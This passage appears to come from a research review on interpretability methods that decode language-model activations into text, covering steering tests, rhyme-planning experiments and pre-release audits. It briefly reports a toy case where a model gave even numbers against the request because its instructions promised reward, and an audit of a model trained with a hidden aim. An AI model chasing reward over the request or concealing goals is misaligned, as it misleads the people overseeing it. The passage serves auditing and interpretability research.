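Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest that future work use a more general test, with inputs to which the target and the decoder would respond differently. For future text, researchers could train the target to finish certain couplets in an unusual way, without training the decoder on those endings. If the decoder then produced the unusual ending, it could not have done so by recovering the first line and continuing the poem itself.

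An example from Karvonen and colleagues partly meets this condition. They used a model trained to play Taboo, in which it helps the user guess a secret word without saying it. The activation oracle revealed the word, "tree". The model learned the word in training, so it need not appear in the text. But if the activations were taken after the model began giving hints, a decoder could recover the hints and guess the word as a human player would. The control is to give a decoder the same hints without activations.

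### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a decoder without using questions and answers. One language model, the verbalizer, describes a single activation in words. Another, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model being studied, and the main stage of training rewards them for accurate reconstruction. The trained pairs reproduced 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

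As with the compressed codes, the verbalizer is not trained to predict future text in the main stage. But in an earlier stage, needed to keep its descriptions readable, it learned to produce descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus had read texts that stopped at random points and described what a language model would use to predict what came next. In one example, the text stopped partway through the name "Joseon", and Opus noted that the name had to be completed. The verbalizer therefore began by imitating forecasts that another model had made from the text.

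Rewarding reconstruction may not remove this habit. Suppose an activation encodes a carrot and the sound of "grab it". The statement "The line will end with 'rabbit'" conveys both facts compactly, so a reconstructor could use it to rebuild the activation even if the target model had not selected a rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the newline mentioned "rabbit" repeatedly, along with "habit". It also referred to text that did not exist, such as a header reading "Foolish poetry!". To test whether the activation really represented "rabbit", they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation at the newline. With strong enough steering, Opus no longer ended the line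 with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time.

This shows that the activation at the newline can influence the end of the line. It's weaker evidence that the original activation contained "rabbit", because the reconstructor produced the added vector from a text that repeatedly mentioned mice. The researchers acknowledge that the vector may have made "mouse" more likely in general. When they replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding the difference, the rhyme did not change in Opus, but it consistently became "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had located the plan.

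Another of their experiments avoids the problem of naming the answer in the edit. In a toy setting, Opus gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made Opus choose odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

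In their case most relevant to future text, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, which few readers would have predicted. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt and well before the model began its reply. Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never any other foreign language. The researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

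A decoder that recovered the English prompt and continued it in the ordinary way would have predicted an English reply. But the verbalizer starts as a copy of a Claude model, and if that copy had also learned from the faulty data, it could have made the same odd prediction from the recovered prompt. Testing a verbalizer built from a model without this flaw would show whether the prediction came from the activations or from the verbalizer. In their audit of a model with a hidden aim, the descriptions sometimes named a fictional study from the model's training, even when the prompt was generic. That verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so it could also have supplied the study's name itself.

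Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbalizer "could in principle perform inference beyond what the activation encodes". They think this is less likely than with a decoder that sees the whole text, because the verbalizer receives only one activation. Its description is also limited to about 500 tokens, so it can't copy out a long prompt, although it sometimes quotes whole sentences. On tasks with known answers, the descriptions' scores rose during training. But they note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tasks, so the scores can't show that the information came from anything other than the text.

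When a verbalizer's description states facts about the text, researchers can check it against the text. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Researchers can't check a claim about an unwritten plan this way. If the model later writes the predicted word, the prediction was right, but either the model or the verbalizer could have made it.

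Anthropic used these descriptions when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest treating them as a convenient source of hypotheses to check by other methods. In an audit, unlike in a test for lookahead, a description is useful if it leads researchers to a real fault, such as the half-translated training data, even when the verbalizer worked out part of the description from the prompt.
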